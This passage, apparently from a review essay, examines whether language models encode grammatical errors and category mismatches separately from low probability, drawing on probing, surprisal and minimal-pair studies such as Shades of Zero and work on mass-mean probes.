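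Across three such experiments and three German language models, surprisal didn't consistently match either response. Words related to the context had lower surprisal even when they were unexpected, especially in the smaller models. Li and Futrell also think that one number per word is too few, so this result doesn't refute them. But they use GPT-2 to estimate expectations, and it may also give related words lower surprisal when they are unexpected. In a shorter version of the study, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) found that surprisal accounted for P600 effects from selectional violations, but not for those from subtler violations of what people know about everyday situations.

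### Separating one mechanism from several

A fair comparison of onsets would first match the anomalies for output surprisal. An experimenter could select equal numbers of agreement-error and category-mismatch pairs in which the anomaly raises the critical word's surprisal by 10 bits over the control. If the model registers only improbability, the two layer profiles should match. If agreement errors still appear earlier, something other than improbability affects the onset.

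Experiments should also control how closely the critical word is related to its context. "Laughed" is barely related to planes and runways, while "sheriffs" is closely related to "prosecutors", and "monopoly" to a game of chess. RoBERTa may therefore be responding to unrelated words rather than to category mismatches. *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* (Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, 2021) varied relatedness and expectedness independently. According to Krieger and colleagues, both affected the N400 but only expectedness affected the P600. The same design would work layer by layer in a language model.

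A difference in onset that remained after these controls still wouldn't prove there are two mechanisms. A single detector could respond to both faults but receive information about number at layer 3 and about animacy at layer 9. One could test for this by combining the faults in one sentence. Osterhout and Nicol's materials already include sentences with both a syntactic and a semantic fault, but Li and colleagues left them out.

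Layerwise surprisal suits such a test because it grows with the square of the hidden state's distance from the centre of the cloud. Suppose the control's hidden state is at the centre and each fault alone moves it by 2 units, which adds ½ × 2² = 2 to its surprisal. If both faults move it in the same direction, they move it by 4 units and add ½ × 4² = 8. If they move it at right angles, the squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8, so they add only ½ × 8 = 4, the sum of the separate effects. If the two faults together add more than that sum, this would therefore be evidence of a shared signal, provided that the response to one fault doesn't weaken when the other is present.

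Another approach is to check whether different faults affect the same parts of the model. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did this for the 67 contrasts in BLiMP and seven models. They defined a unit as one position in the hidden state at one layer. For each contrast, they selected the 1 per cent of units whose activity best separated ungrammatical from grammatical sentences, then counted how many units each pair of contrasts shared. The overlap expected by chance is about 1 per cent.

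The overlap in selected units averaged 15 to 23 per cent between different types of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, and 6 to 8 per cent between agreement and other kinds of contrast. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 contrasts, although one in Gemma was selected for 52. These results are evidence against both a single set of units for all grammatical errors and a completely separate set for each rule. Low overlap is hard to interpret, though, because the same position counts as a different unit at each layer. A single process that registered two faults at different layers would therefore seem to use different units.

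Applying the method to the three kinds of anomaly would require comparing overlaps within each layer and adding selectional and commonsense pairs matched for surprisal. If "The plane laughed" shared no more units with other category mismatches than with equally improbable sentences that contain no such mismatch, there would be little reason to think that category mismatches have their own mechanism.

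## Do models represent grammatical error separately from low probability?

Researchers have far more labelled examples of grammatical errors than of category mistakes, so it is easier to look for a signal distinct from low probability in grammar. If models registered a wrong verb ending only as a low probability, there would be little reason to expect a separate signal for a category mistake such as "the plane laughed".

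### The dispute over string probability

Some linguists doubt that a system trained only to assign probabilities can represent grammaticality at all. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) quotes Roni Katzir, who called the distinction between probability and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models. The paper also answers two 2024 papers in which Evelina Leivada and her co-authors object to minimal pairs, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a nearly identical one next to it. Leivada and her co-authors argue that if probability measured grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

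No such threshold exists. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which contains a common type of agreement error, with a correct sentence about a key "so thoroughly rusted that it was impossible to fit into the keyhole". GPT-2's probabilities for the two differ by a factor of 146 trillion. (Wang and colleagues write that the correct sentence is the more probable one. This looks like a slip, because their argument requires the opposite and the correct sentence is twice as long.)

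Probability doesn't separate grammatical errors from other faults either. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) started from 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways. In this example, they replaced "cold water" with a less frequent phrase ("cold beer"), the wrong word order ("water cold"), something odd but drinkable ("cold tears") and something undrinkable ("cold laptops"). They measured how much each change raised the sentence's surprisal in eight models.

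Leivada and colleagues reasoned that if surprisal tracks grammaticality, the wrong word order should raise it most. But phrases like "cold laptops" raised it more than the wrong word order did in all eight models, by an average of 2.3 to 4.7 units across models. Phrases describing odd but drinkable things did not differ significantly from the wrong word order in seven models, and raised surprisal more in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues therefore object, as Li and colleagues did, that surprisal doesn't identify the kind of fault.

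The ranking may not be general. Each condition contains only one type of fault, and "water cold" is a mild one, since Spanish puts adjectives after nouns and all the models may have seen Spanish text. Reversing two words also leaves the vocabulary unchanged, while "laptops" is unrelated to the rest of the sentence. But the objection depends only on different faults having similar surprisal, not on the ranking.

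### Message and error as separate causes

Hu and colleagues agree that probability isn't grammaticality, but argue that it can still provide evidence about grammar. In their theory, a writer first has a message m and then either words it correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string adds up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

P(string) = Σ P(string | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

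If each message has exactly one correct wording and errors are rare, a correct sentence is about as probable as its message. The probability of a sentence with one error is then roughly that of its message multiplied by ε/K, where ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors the writer could have made.

Their example is about moons. Suppose that ε is 1 in 100 and K is 100, so that each particular error costs a factor of 10,000. Suppose also that messages about one moon are much more common than messages about several. With invented probabilities for the messages, the theory gives:

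| String | Likely message | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | One moon | 10^−6 |
| The moon emerge | One moon, with an error | 10^−10 |
| The moons emerge | Several moons | 10^−11 |

The ungrammatical string is ten times more probable than the grammatical one below it, and GPT-2 also ranks them in this order. Minimal pairs are useful because, unlike these two strings, their members share a message. Dividing the probability of "The moon emerge" by that of "The moon emerges" cancels out the probability of the message and leaves only the effect of the error.

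The cancellation can fail even in a well-made pair. "The moons emerges" is one error away from "The moons emerge", but it is also one error away from the much more common "The moon emerges". By the same calculation, the ungrammatical sentence has a probability of about 10^−10, which makes it more probable than its correct partner. Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the ungrammatical sentence is not one error away from a far more probable message. When a model gets a pair wrong, this assumption is therefore one thing to check before concluding that the model doesn't know the rule.

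Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in each pair were strongly correlated, as they should be if the sentences share a message. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning. Differences in log-probability also correlated with differences in human acceptability ratings. In English, this correlation was also weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, but the Chinese data didn't show this clearly.

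They then pooled the English sentences, ignoring the pairs, and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones using five scores, including the average log-probability per token and a score that corrects for word frequency. The AUC never exceeded 0.75 for GPT-2 or a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Yet the same models ranked about 80 per cent of the pairs correctly.

Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models almost always write grammatical text when the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap so much. Their formula suggests an explanation. If ε is 1 in 100, correct wordings receive 99 per cent of the probability of every message, so a model that picks sentences according to their probability will rarely make an error. The probabilities still overlap because a correct sentence about an unusual subject can be less probable than an ungrammatical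 sentence about a common one.

The theory answers the demand for a threshold, but it doesn't show that models represent grammaticality. Its variable g is part of an account of how people produce text. Any model that matched the statistics of that text closely enough would show the same three patterns, even if its hidden states contained nothing corresponding to g.

It also leaves open whether category mistakes are grammatical errors. "The plane laughed" has low probability whether it is the correct wording of a very improbable message or, as Chomsky's 1965 account holds, an error.

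### A probe trained on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues looked for something like g in the hidden states. They avoided training a probe on the benchmarks they wanted to test it on. Instead, they took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from Project Gutenberg's collection of books, and damaged them in one of three ways:

- They inserted one to five random words, as in "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away".
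- They deleted one to five words, as in "They allowed to be credible".
- They shuffled five neighbouring words, as in "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come".

Some of the originals will contain errors, and some of the damaged sentences will still be correct. As a check, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 sentences of each kind. It accepted about 94 per cent of the originals and 6 per cent of the damaged ones.

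Wang and colleagues trained a standard probe for each layer in six models with between one and nine billion parameters. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token, usually a full stop, because only that state can reflect the entire sentence. For each model, they kept the layer whose probe did best on damaged sentences they had set aside. This layer was between 31 and 63 per cent of the way up.

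They then compared the probe's score with the average log-probability per token on three collections of human-made or human-labelled examples. CoLA contains 10,657 separate sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and SyntaxGym has 2,412 sentences that test particular rules. Each range in the table runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound of the six models' 95 per cent confidence intervals.

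| Test | Measure | Probe | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Accuracy on pairs | 0.80–0.88 | 0.75–0.80 |
| BLiMP | AUC, ignoring the pairs | 0.71–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.74–0.82 | 0.62–0.70 |
| SyntaxGym | AUC | 0.55–0.71 | 0.49–0.56 |

On BLiMP, the probe's advantage over probability is larger when sentences are scored individually than when they are compared in pairs. This fits the theory of Hu and colleagues, since differences in the messages that sentences convey make probability a worse guide to grammaticality mainly when the sentences aren't paired. The probe still makes many mistakes. Its AUC of 0.75 means that a random ungrammatical sentence scores higher than a random grammatical one a quarter of the time.

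The probe's advantage also depends on the rule. For words such as "ever", the probe ranked 80 to 91 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 67 to 72 per cent for probability. For ellipsis, probability did better in all six models. The probe did better on argument structure, which in BLiMP includes "Amanda was respected by some picture". Wang and colleagues give one score for the whole category, so it isn't clear whether the probe detects that the picture is inanimate or only the more syntactic errors in that category.

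The probe also works in languages other than English, so it can't be responding to a list of English word sequences. Wang and colleagues tested the English-trained probes from four of the models on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. The probes matched or beat probability on every AUC comparison. With Gemma 2 9B, for example, the AUC for Swedish was 0.83 for the probe and 0.66 for probability. Probability did better only at ranking the Dutch minimal pairs.

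To test whether the probe is just a better detector of odd text than probability is, Wang and colleagues used pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Probability did substantially better than the probe on these pairs, reversing the earlier result. If the probe were simply better at detecting odd text, it should have done better in both comparisons.

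This reversal is good evidence that the probe and probability measure different things. The probe may still respond to meaning, because it can score worse than probability and still be well above chance. The plausibility pairs come from *Event knowledge in large language models* and include selectional violations, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", as well as milder oddities. To study type checks, it would help to score the selectional violations separately, since a probe for grammaticality might respond to them and not to events that are merely unlikely.

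### How independent is the probe of probability?

Wang and colleagues also compared the probe's score with the model's probability for each sentence. The rank correlation was between 0.23 and 0.47 in 17 of 18 comparisons (six models on three collections) and 0.09 in the other. The probe's score therefore isn't simply a measure of the sentence's probability.

However, log-probability can be partly recovered from the same hidden states. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a text's average log-probability so far, and it explained 51 to 73 per cent of the variance, depending on the model and on whether they used every token or only the last one. The grammaticality probe could therefore be relying partly on this information. Giving it the log-probability as an extra input didn't consistently improve its results, but this could mean either that probability is irrelevant once the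 hidden state is known or that the probe had already extracted what it needed.

The weak correlations don't show whether models represent grammatical error separately from low probability, because a probe that measured only part of the probability would also produce them. In the theory of Hu and colleagues, a sentence's log-probability is the log-probability of its message minus a penalty for any error. Suppose the messages' log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 10, and half of the sentences contain one error that makes them 10,000 times less likely, a penalty of 9.2 in natural log units. The penalty then has a standard deviation of 4.6, and if it is unrelated to the message, the total has a standard deviation of √(10² + 4.6²), or about 11. If a probe recovered the penalty perfectly, its correlation with the sentence's log-probability would have a magnitude of only 4.6/11, or about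 0.42.

These results rule out the idea that the probe detects low probability as such. It could still be detecting that a sentence is less probable than a sentence with the same message should be. Whether to call this grammaticality or a refined kind of surprisal is partly a matter of definition. But to detect it, a model would need some estimate of what the correct sentence should have been, which plain graded surprisal doesn't provide.

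### One direction for many errors

A probe trained on every type of damage at once might succeed on 67 contrasts by combining dozens of unrelated cues. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) asked whether different errors share a single signal. (Jane Li is not the Li of the 2021 study.) They examined 25 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

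Their method, mass-mean probing, is simpler than an ordinary probe. It averages the hidden states of the grammatical sentences to get μ¹ and those of the ungrammatical ones to get μ⁰, then subtracts:

θ = μ¹ − μ⁰

The result is an arrow that points from the average ungrammatical sentence to the average grammatical one. To classify a new hidden state x, the probe computes

g(x) = σ(θᵀx)

Here θᵀx multiplies each number in x by the matching number in θ and sums the products, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The probe classes a sentence as grammatical if this value is above 0.5, which happens when the total is above zero. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the averages are (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is the difference between them, (2, 1). A new sentence at (0.5, −0.4) has a total of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.6,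 so the probe classes it as grammatical.

A mass-mean probe has no weights to adjust, so it is less likely than an ordinary probe to fit quirks of those sentences, but it also misses distinctions that an ordinary probe would find. Li and Kim used only the last layer, which is well above the layers where Wang and colleagues got their best results. The earlier Gaussian method had also lost accuracy at the last layer in all three of its models. Li and Kim's accuracies therefore probably understate what the models encode. Before fitting the probe, they subtracted each token's average state to reduce the influence of particular words.

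A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the gap was at least five percentage points. This is a low bar, and even in the five models with the strongest signal, average accuracy in English was only 66.6 per cent.

For the first experiment, Li and Kim trained a probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 contrasts in BLiMP. The probe succeeded on 13 per cent of the contrasts in the smallest model and 94 per cent in the largest Qwen3 model. It succeeded on at least 40 per cent in every model except the smallest.

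They then trained each probe on one contrast, using 40 contrasts for which they knew the exact word where the sentence goes wrong, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes at the word before the error found nothing beyond noise, as expected, because the sentence is still correct at that point. Probes at the error and at the final punctuation mark often succeeded. Those at the punctuation mark succeeded on more contrasts, but those at the error were more accurate when they succeeded.

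A probe trained on one kind of error often worked on others. Excluding cases where the training and test contrasts belonged to the same phenomenon lowered the success rate at the final punctuation mark by an average of only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy depended more on the phenomenon, averaging 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena at the final mark and 14 points higher at the error. The models therefore seem to have a shared signal as well as signals specific to particular rules. Similarly, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different contrasts share some units but not most of them.

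Two of the 40 contrasts are BLiMP's animacy violations. Li and Kim label them "S-selection", short for semantic selection, and count them as grammatical errors. Training on agreement errors and testing on these two contrasts alone would test whether selectional violations share the signal. Li and Kim plot the results for every combination of contrasts, but their averages combine these two with the other 38.

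### Improbable grammar and probable errors

Next, Li and Kim trained the probe on a deliberately misleading sample, with grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the data and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, and would then misclassify ordinary test sentences, in which errors tend to lower the probability.

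Accuracy hardly fell. The largest drop in any model was 3.19 percentage points, and in one model accuracy rose by 6.12. In another version, Li and Kim made probability a helpful cue by choosing probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy again changed little, by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Except in the smallest models, nearly all probes that had succeeded with ordinary training also succeeded with misleading training.

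This is the best evidence against the simplest form of graded surprisal, at least for grammar. It is stronger evidence than a weak correlation because it removes the usual link between error and low probability in the training data and shows that the probe still works without it.

But the experiment controls the probability of the whole sentence, not of each word. Suppose an ungrammatical sentence has five words with surprisals of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 15 bits, and a grammatical one has five words of 7 bits each. The ungrammatical sentence is more probable overall (27 bits against 35), yet it contains the most surprising word. A hidden state that encoded sudden rises in surprisal would therefore still separate the two sentences. Ruling this out would also require matching the sentences on the surprisal of their most surprising word, or on how far it exceeds that of the other words.

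### Is it grammar or general oddness?

People also find sentences unacceptable for reasons unrelated to grammar. If the models had only a general signal for oddness, a probe trained on grammatical errors should also detect these faults. Li and Kim tested this on 26 contrasts in which all or nearly all the sentences are grammatical. Six concern how possible an event is, using sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025). Eleven compare true statements with false ones, and the remaining nine use human ratings of qualities such as how easy the sentence is to picture.

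Probes trained on one grammatical contrast succeeded on another in 55.9 per cent of cases. Probes trained on grammatical contrasts succeeded on non-grammatical ones in 11.2 per cent of cases, and probes trained on non-grammatical contrasts succeeded on grammatical ones in 11.5 per cent. These figures are shares of successful probes, not accuracies, so 11.2 per cent isn't below chance. With a success threshold chosen to avoid false positives, unrelated contrasts should give a figure close to zero.

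A signal could transfer between different kinds of grammatical error because it tracks grammaticality or because the errors are all odd. If oddness were the reason, the signal should transfer to implausible events about as well as it does to another kind of grammatical error. The overall rate is five times lower for implausible events, so general oddness can't explain most of the transfer between grammatical errors.

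For semantic anomalies, however, the average is less informative than it looks, because most of the 26 contrasts don't involve oddness. There is no reason to expect a signal of oddness to distinguish a true statement about a city from a false one, or an exciting sentence from a dull one. If grammar probes succeeded on all six event contrasts and no others, the rate would be 6/26, or 23 per cent, so a rate of 11.2 per cent could mean that they succeed on about half of the event contrasts. Li and Kim report that the successes are concentrated in a few contrasts, so a separate figure for the event contrasts would be more useful than the average.

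The SCaMP benchmark has two versions of each grammatical contrast, one with plausible sentences and one in which every sentence, grammatical or not, violates a selectional restriction. Li and Kim trained probes on the plausible version and tested them on both. A probe that detects general oddness should fail on the implausible version, because both sentences in each pair are odd.

Average accuracy was only 1.06 percentage points lower on the implausible sentences, and the largest drop in any model was 4.34 points. When a probe succeeded on a plausible contrast, it also succeeded on the implausible one about 90 per cent of the time. The hidden states differ between grammatical and ungrammatical nonsense, a distinction people also make when they recognize Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical.

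This result shows that the signal for grammatical errors is still detectable when a sentence contains a category mistake, but not that the signal is unchanged. If a selectional violation moved every sentence equally towards the ungrammatical side, the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would still be as far apart as before. The probe could then still separate them if Li and Kim centred each set of hidden states on its own average. The missing test is to compare where two grammatical sentences, "The plane landed" and "The plane laughed", fall on the probe's scale.

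Li and Kim also tried to remove general acceptability from the probe, by a method they call boundary tilting. They computed a second arrow, φ, from one of the non-grammatical contrasts or from the average of all of them, and subtracted the part of θ that points along it:

θ_φ = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

If θ is (2, 1) and φ is (0, 3), then θ · φ is 3 and ‖φ‖², the squared length of φ, is 9. Subtracting 3/9 of φ, or (0, 1), from θ gives the tilted arrow (2, 0). Differences in the direction of φ no longer change a vector's dot product with this arrow.

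The tilted probes did about as well on grammar as the originals, even when φ was the non-grammatical arrow most similar to θ. As a control, Li and Kim instead took φ from the average of 26 other grammar probes. The tilted probe could then no longer separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, which confirms that the method can remove a signal and that the grammar probes depend heavily on a shared direction.

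The tilting test is not fully independent of the transfer test. Removing φ can matter only to the extent that the two arrows overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, for instance, the tilted arrow keeps √(1 − 0.3²), or 95 per cent, of its original length. Little transfer between the contrasts already suggests a small overlap, so it isn't surprising that removing φ did little harm. A single arrow may also fail to capture everything that a model encodes about plausibility. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the probes work mainly by detecting a broader kind of acceptability.

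### What the model does with the signal

None of these experiments shows that a model uses the signal, because a probe alone can't establish that. Li and Kim also acknowledge that the mechanism placing a sentence on one side of the boundary is unknown.

Li and Kim's comparison of probes and probabilities suggests that what the probe detects is only loosely related to the model's output. When they ranked BLiMP's pairs by both methods, some contrasts were easier to detect with the probe in nearly all models, while others were easier to detect from probability. They conclude that grammatical information in the hidden states doesn't always reach the output. In the opposite cases, a model's predictions follow a rule although the probe barely detects violations of it, so the model doesn't seem to need the shared direction to make those predictions.

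The signal also can't be the reason the wrong word had a low probability. A left-to-right model computes the probability of "likes" from the hidden state at "dogs", where the probe finds nothing. The signal appears once the model has processed "likes", so it can affect only later predictions.

Representing grammatical error separately from low probability might help a model predict text. Li and Kim mention a hypothesis that models represent truth because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so tracking them helps to predict what comes next. If grammatical errors also cluster in the training text, as they might in hastily typed messages, a model would benefit from recording that it has just seen one. Nobody has yet tested this for grammar, but the training data of the Pythia and OLMo models is public, so researchers could.

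A more direct test would move the hidden state after a correct sentence along θ, towards the ungrammatical side. If the model then assigned a higher probability to errors in the next sentence, it would be using the signal. If its predictions didn't change, the signal would more likely be a by-product of other computations. If nonsense and rare words also became more probable, the direction would be less specific to grammar than the probes suggest.

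## Do models separate nonsense from the merely impossible?

Grammatical errors leave a signal in hidden states that low probability alone doesn't explain. To test whether category mismatches do too, an experimenter needs equally unlikely events with no mismatch, and impossible events come closest. Baking a cake inside a freezer and baking one inside a sigh both have a likelihood of practically zero. But a freezer is a physical container, so the first event violates only physics, whereas a sigh isn't the kind of thing that can contain a cake. A model that registered only the likelihood of events would treat the two alike.

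The match isn't perfect, because a model computes the probability of words rather than events. The words "freezer" and "cake" often appear in the same text, while "sigh" and "cake" rarely do.

### Four classes of event

For *Shades of Zero*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman wrote 70 beginnings of a phrase and gave each one five endings:

| Class of ending | baking a cake inside … | chilling a drink using … | washing your hair with … | smashing a pumpkin using … |
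|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | ice | shampoo | a hammer |
| Improbable | an airfryer | snow | detergent | a boulder |
| Impossible | a freezer | fire | a rainbow | a leaf |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | yesterday | applause | a number |
| Ungrammatical | grasp | onto | if | remember |

The inconceivable endings name something non-physical where the phrase needs a physical thing, so they are category mismatches. Only the models were given the ungrammatical endings, which serve as a baseline.

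In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into probable, improbable, impossible and "nonsense" (the researchers' "inconceivable" class). Their answers matched the researchers' labels for 96 per cent of the probable phrases, 55 per cent of the improbable, 63 per cent of the impossible and 83 per cent of the inconceivable, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Most disagreements were between neighbouring classes. People called 24 per cent of the impossible phrases nonsense and 16 per cent of the inconceivable ones impossible.

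Another 50 people rated how likely each event was by moving a slider from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable ones, 5.0 for impossible ones and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, and the last two did not differ significantly. People therefore don't seem to recognise nonsense by applying a cut-off to how likely they think an event is. However, a slider is too coarse to show a difference between one in a million and one in a trillion. Hu, Sosa and Ullman say people might agree on an order if they had to rank the inconceivable events.

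### Surprisal across the classes

The third experiment measured the surprisal of each ending, averaged over its tokens, in three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3. In every model, average surprisal rose with each class, in the order of the rows above. The next table gives the size of each step after correcting statistically for how common the ending is in text. Asterisks mark steps that were not significant. The last column is for a model that only counts how often strings of words occur in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens.

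| Step | GPT-2 (smallest) | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Counting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable to improbable | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 0.38* |
| Improbable to impossible | 0.87 | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.10* |
| Impossible to inconceivable | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 0.39* |
| Inconceivable to ungrammatical | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 0.50 |

If these are natural-log units, a step of 1.30 means each token is about 3.7 times less probable on average. So the language models separate impossible from inconceivable phrases, whereas people's likelihood ratings don't. The counting model hardly separates any of the classes, so the language models must rely on more than which strings appeared in their training data.

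The step sizes are weak evidence for a type check. If a mismatch triggered a separate penalty, one might expect a large step from impossible to inconceivable. In GPT-2 this is the largest of the three steps between grammatical classes, but in Llama 3 it is no larger than the step from improbable to impossible. But the researchers chose the endings by hand, and stranger impossible events or milder improbable ones would have changed the steps. Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that degrees of probability best explain the models' behaviour, while people may rely on something more like a type error. They stress that they have no direct evidence that people use type-based computation or that models don't.

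Averaging over tokens could also distort the comparison. Suppose "a" has a surprisal of 2 and "freezer" has 14, so "a freezer" averages 8. If "yesterday" also has a surprisal of 14, it would look much worse than "a freezer" because it has no article to lower its average, even though the two words "yesterday" and "freezer" are equally unexpected. All four ungrammatical endings in the examples are single words, and abstract nouns such as "applause" often appear without an article too. The correction for frequency hints at this problem, since more common endings had higher surprisal, not lower. That would make sense if single words are more common than phrases and have no easily predicted article to lower their average.

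### When the wrong word fits the topic

An earlier paper, *Event knowledge in large language models* by Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, compared sentences about ordinary events with versions in which the participants swap roles. In 128 pairs, one participant is a person and the other a thing, so the swap usually produces a category mismatch, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129 pairs, both participants are animate, so the swapped version is only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". Five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT of 2023, gave the plausible version a higher score in 93 to 98 per cent of the first set but only 74 to 84 per cent of the second.

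The gap could reflect either a category boundary or a difference of degree. Human raters judged the difference in plausibility to be about twice as large in the pairs with a thing (0.78 against 0.38, on a scale where 1 is the maximum), which would also make it easier to detect. A much simpler system, the Structured Distributional Model, got 90 per cent of the pairs with a thing right and was at chance on the others. It has no type check and only scores each noun by its similarity to nouns that usually fill the same role, a measure much like class preference.

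Kauf and colleagues described the laptop sentences as "impossible", but they would count as inconceivable under the four-way scheme. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, also use "impossible" for animacy violations. They point out that in most earlier comparisons the possible sentence was also the typical one, so a preference for typical events would be enough to succeed. They took 154 sets of English sentences from a psychological experiment, with endings that vary in typicality and in how closely they relate to the topic. One set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends in one of five words:

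- "doctor" is typical and related to the topic.
- "patient" is possible but atypical, and related.
- "guest" is possible but atypical, and unrelated.
- "medication" is a mismatch, and related.
- "stamp" is a mismatch, and unrelated.

A model scores a point when it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the mismatch. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among 40 models, the largest of which have 14 billion parameters.

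| Possible ending | Mismatched ending | Llama 3.1 8B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 1.000 | 0.955–1.000 |
| doctor | medication | 0.981 | 0.858–0.981 |
| patient | stamp | 0.974 | 0.871–0.987 |
| patient | medication | 0.794 | 0.690–0.794 |
| guest | stamp | 0.794 | 0.684–0.845 |
| guest | medication | 0.310 | 0.168–0.426 |

In the bottom row, every model does worse than guessing, and Gemma 2 9B has the lowest score. The models usually assign a higher probability to medication discovering the cure than to a guest discovering it. Bigger models do no better. Michaelov and colleagues tracked ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through their training. The models generally improved on the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one.

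Mandarin sentences gave a similar result. When the possible word was unrelated and the mismatched word was related, scores ranged from 0.224 to 0.500. Even when both words were unrelated, many models scored close to chance. The Mandarin scores are less precise because they come from only 57 pairs.

These results are evidence against a type check that filters predictions. Such a filter would give "medication" almost no probability however well it suited the topic, so models would prefer "guest". Category still seems to influence predictions, because when neither word relates to the topic, as with "guest" and "stamp", most models prefer the person in about three-quarters of the pairs or more. But a word's relation to the topic can outweigh its category, and word frequency also seems to matter. In a statistical analysis of the English pairs, models did better when the possible word was common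 and worse when the mismatched word was common, and Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge frequency as a possible confound.

Relatedness could also explain the surprisal results in *Shades of Zero*. Freezers and cakes both belong in kitchens, and fire and chilling both involve temperature, but "sigh" and "yesterday" have little to do with cakes or chilling. If most of the 70 items follow this pattern, the impossible endings would have lower surprisal than the inconceivable ones even in a model that was insensitive to categories. The counting model's failure doesn't rule this out, because that model tracks exact strings of words, not topics.

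### A direction from impossible to nonsense

A left-to-right model computes the probability of "medication" before it processes the word, so the topic might skew its prediction and the model might still register the mismatch afterwards. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for signs of the mismatch in the hidden state at the full stop.

Lepori and colleagues start with pairs of sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". For each pair, they subtract the hidden state of the impossible sentence from that of the inconceivable one, then average the differences over all pairs. They call the result a modal difference vector, since "modal" refers to what is possible, impossible or necessary. It is the same kind of vector that Li and Kim used for grammaticality, because the average of the differences equals the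 difference of the averages.

To classify a new pair, Lepori and colleagues scored each sentence's hidden state against the vector, as Li and Kim did, but compared the two scores with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. They classified the sentence with the higher score as inconceivable.

The researchers used the items from *Shades of Zero* to compute a separate vector for each of the six pairings of the four classes, and chose a layer for each vector by five-fold cross-validation. They then tested the vectors on three other collections. One contains biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings. The other two, the role reversals of Kauf and colleagues and the sentences Michaelov and colleagues had used, contain animacy violations.

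In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability on every pairing in these collections, sometimes by a wide margin. They also worked on pairs in which the mismatched word is related to the topic, such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" and the same sentence ending in "traveler". Probability systematically misranks such pairs. The two sets of findings are compatible because the topic can make a mismatched word more probable than a merely unlikely one, while the hidden state after the word still separates the two sentences correctly.

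This also comes close to the test of independence from probability. The probabilities order many of the pairs wrongly and the vectors don't, so the vectors can't simply be a record of how improbable each sentence was. The simplest form of graded surprisal can't explain this, but class preference can, because microscopes fit "funded" worse than travellers do.

A response to the noun alone could also explain this result. In these pairs, the possible endings are all people and the mismatched ones are all things, so a hidden state that encoded only what the last noun denotes would separate them. A baseline from Lepori and colleagues makes this plausible. They found the three main axes along which hidden states vary in ordinary Wikipedia text and used the best of these in place of the modal vector. That axis did well on the same pairs, although it had nothing to do with nonsense. It failed on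 the role reversals, where both sentences contain the same words and the modal vectors still succeeded. But probability also distinguishes those sentences, so a vector that responded partly to the type of noun and partly to improbability might pass both tests without registering a mismatch as such.

Models with fewer than two billion parameters did worse, and their vectors separated probable from inconceivable sentences in the new collections less accurately than probability did. The vectors came from mismatches of concreteness ("inside a sigh"), while the new sentences contained mismatches of animacy, so these models don't seem to have a single direction for both kinds of mismatch. The larger models may have one, as a general type check would require, but a shared direction could also represent implausibility of any kind.

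### Mismatch or abstract noun?

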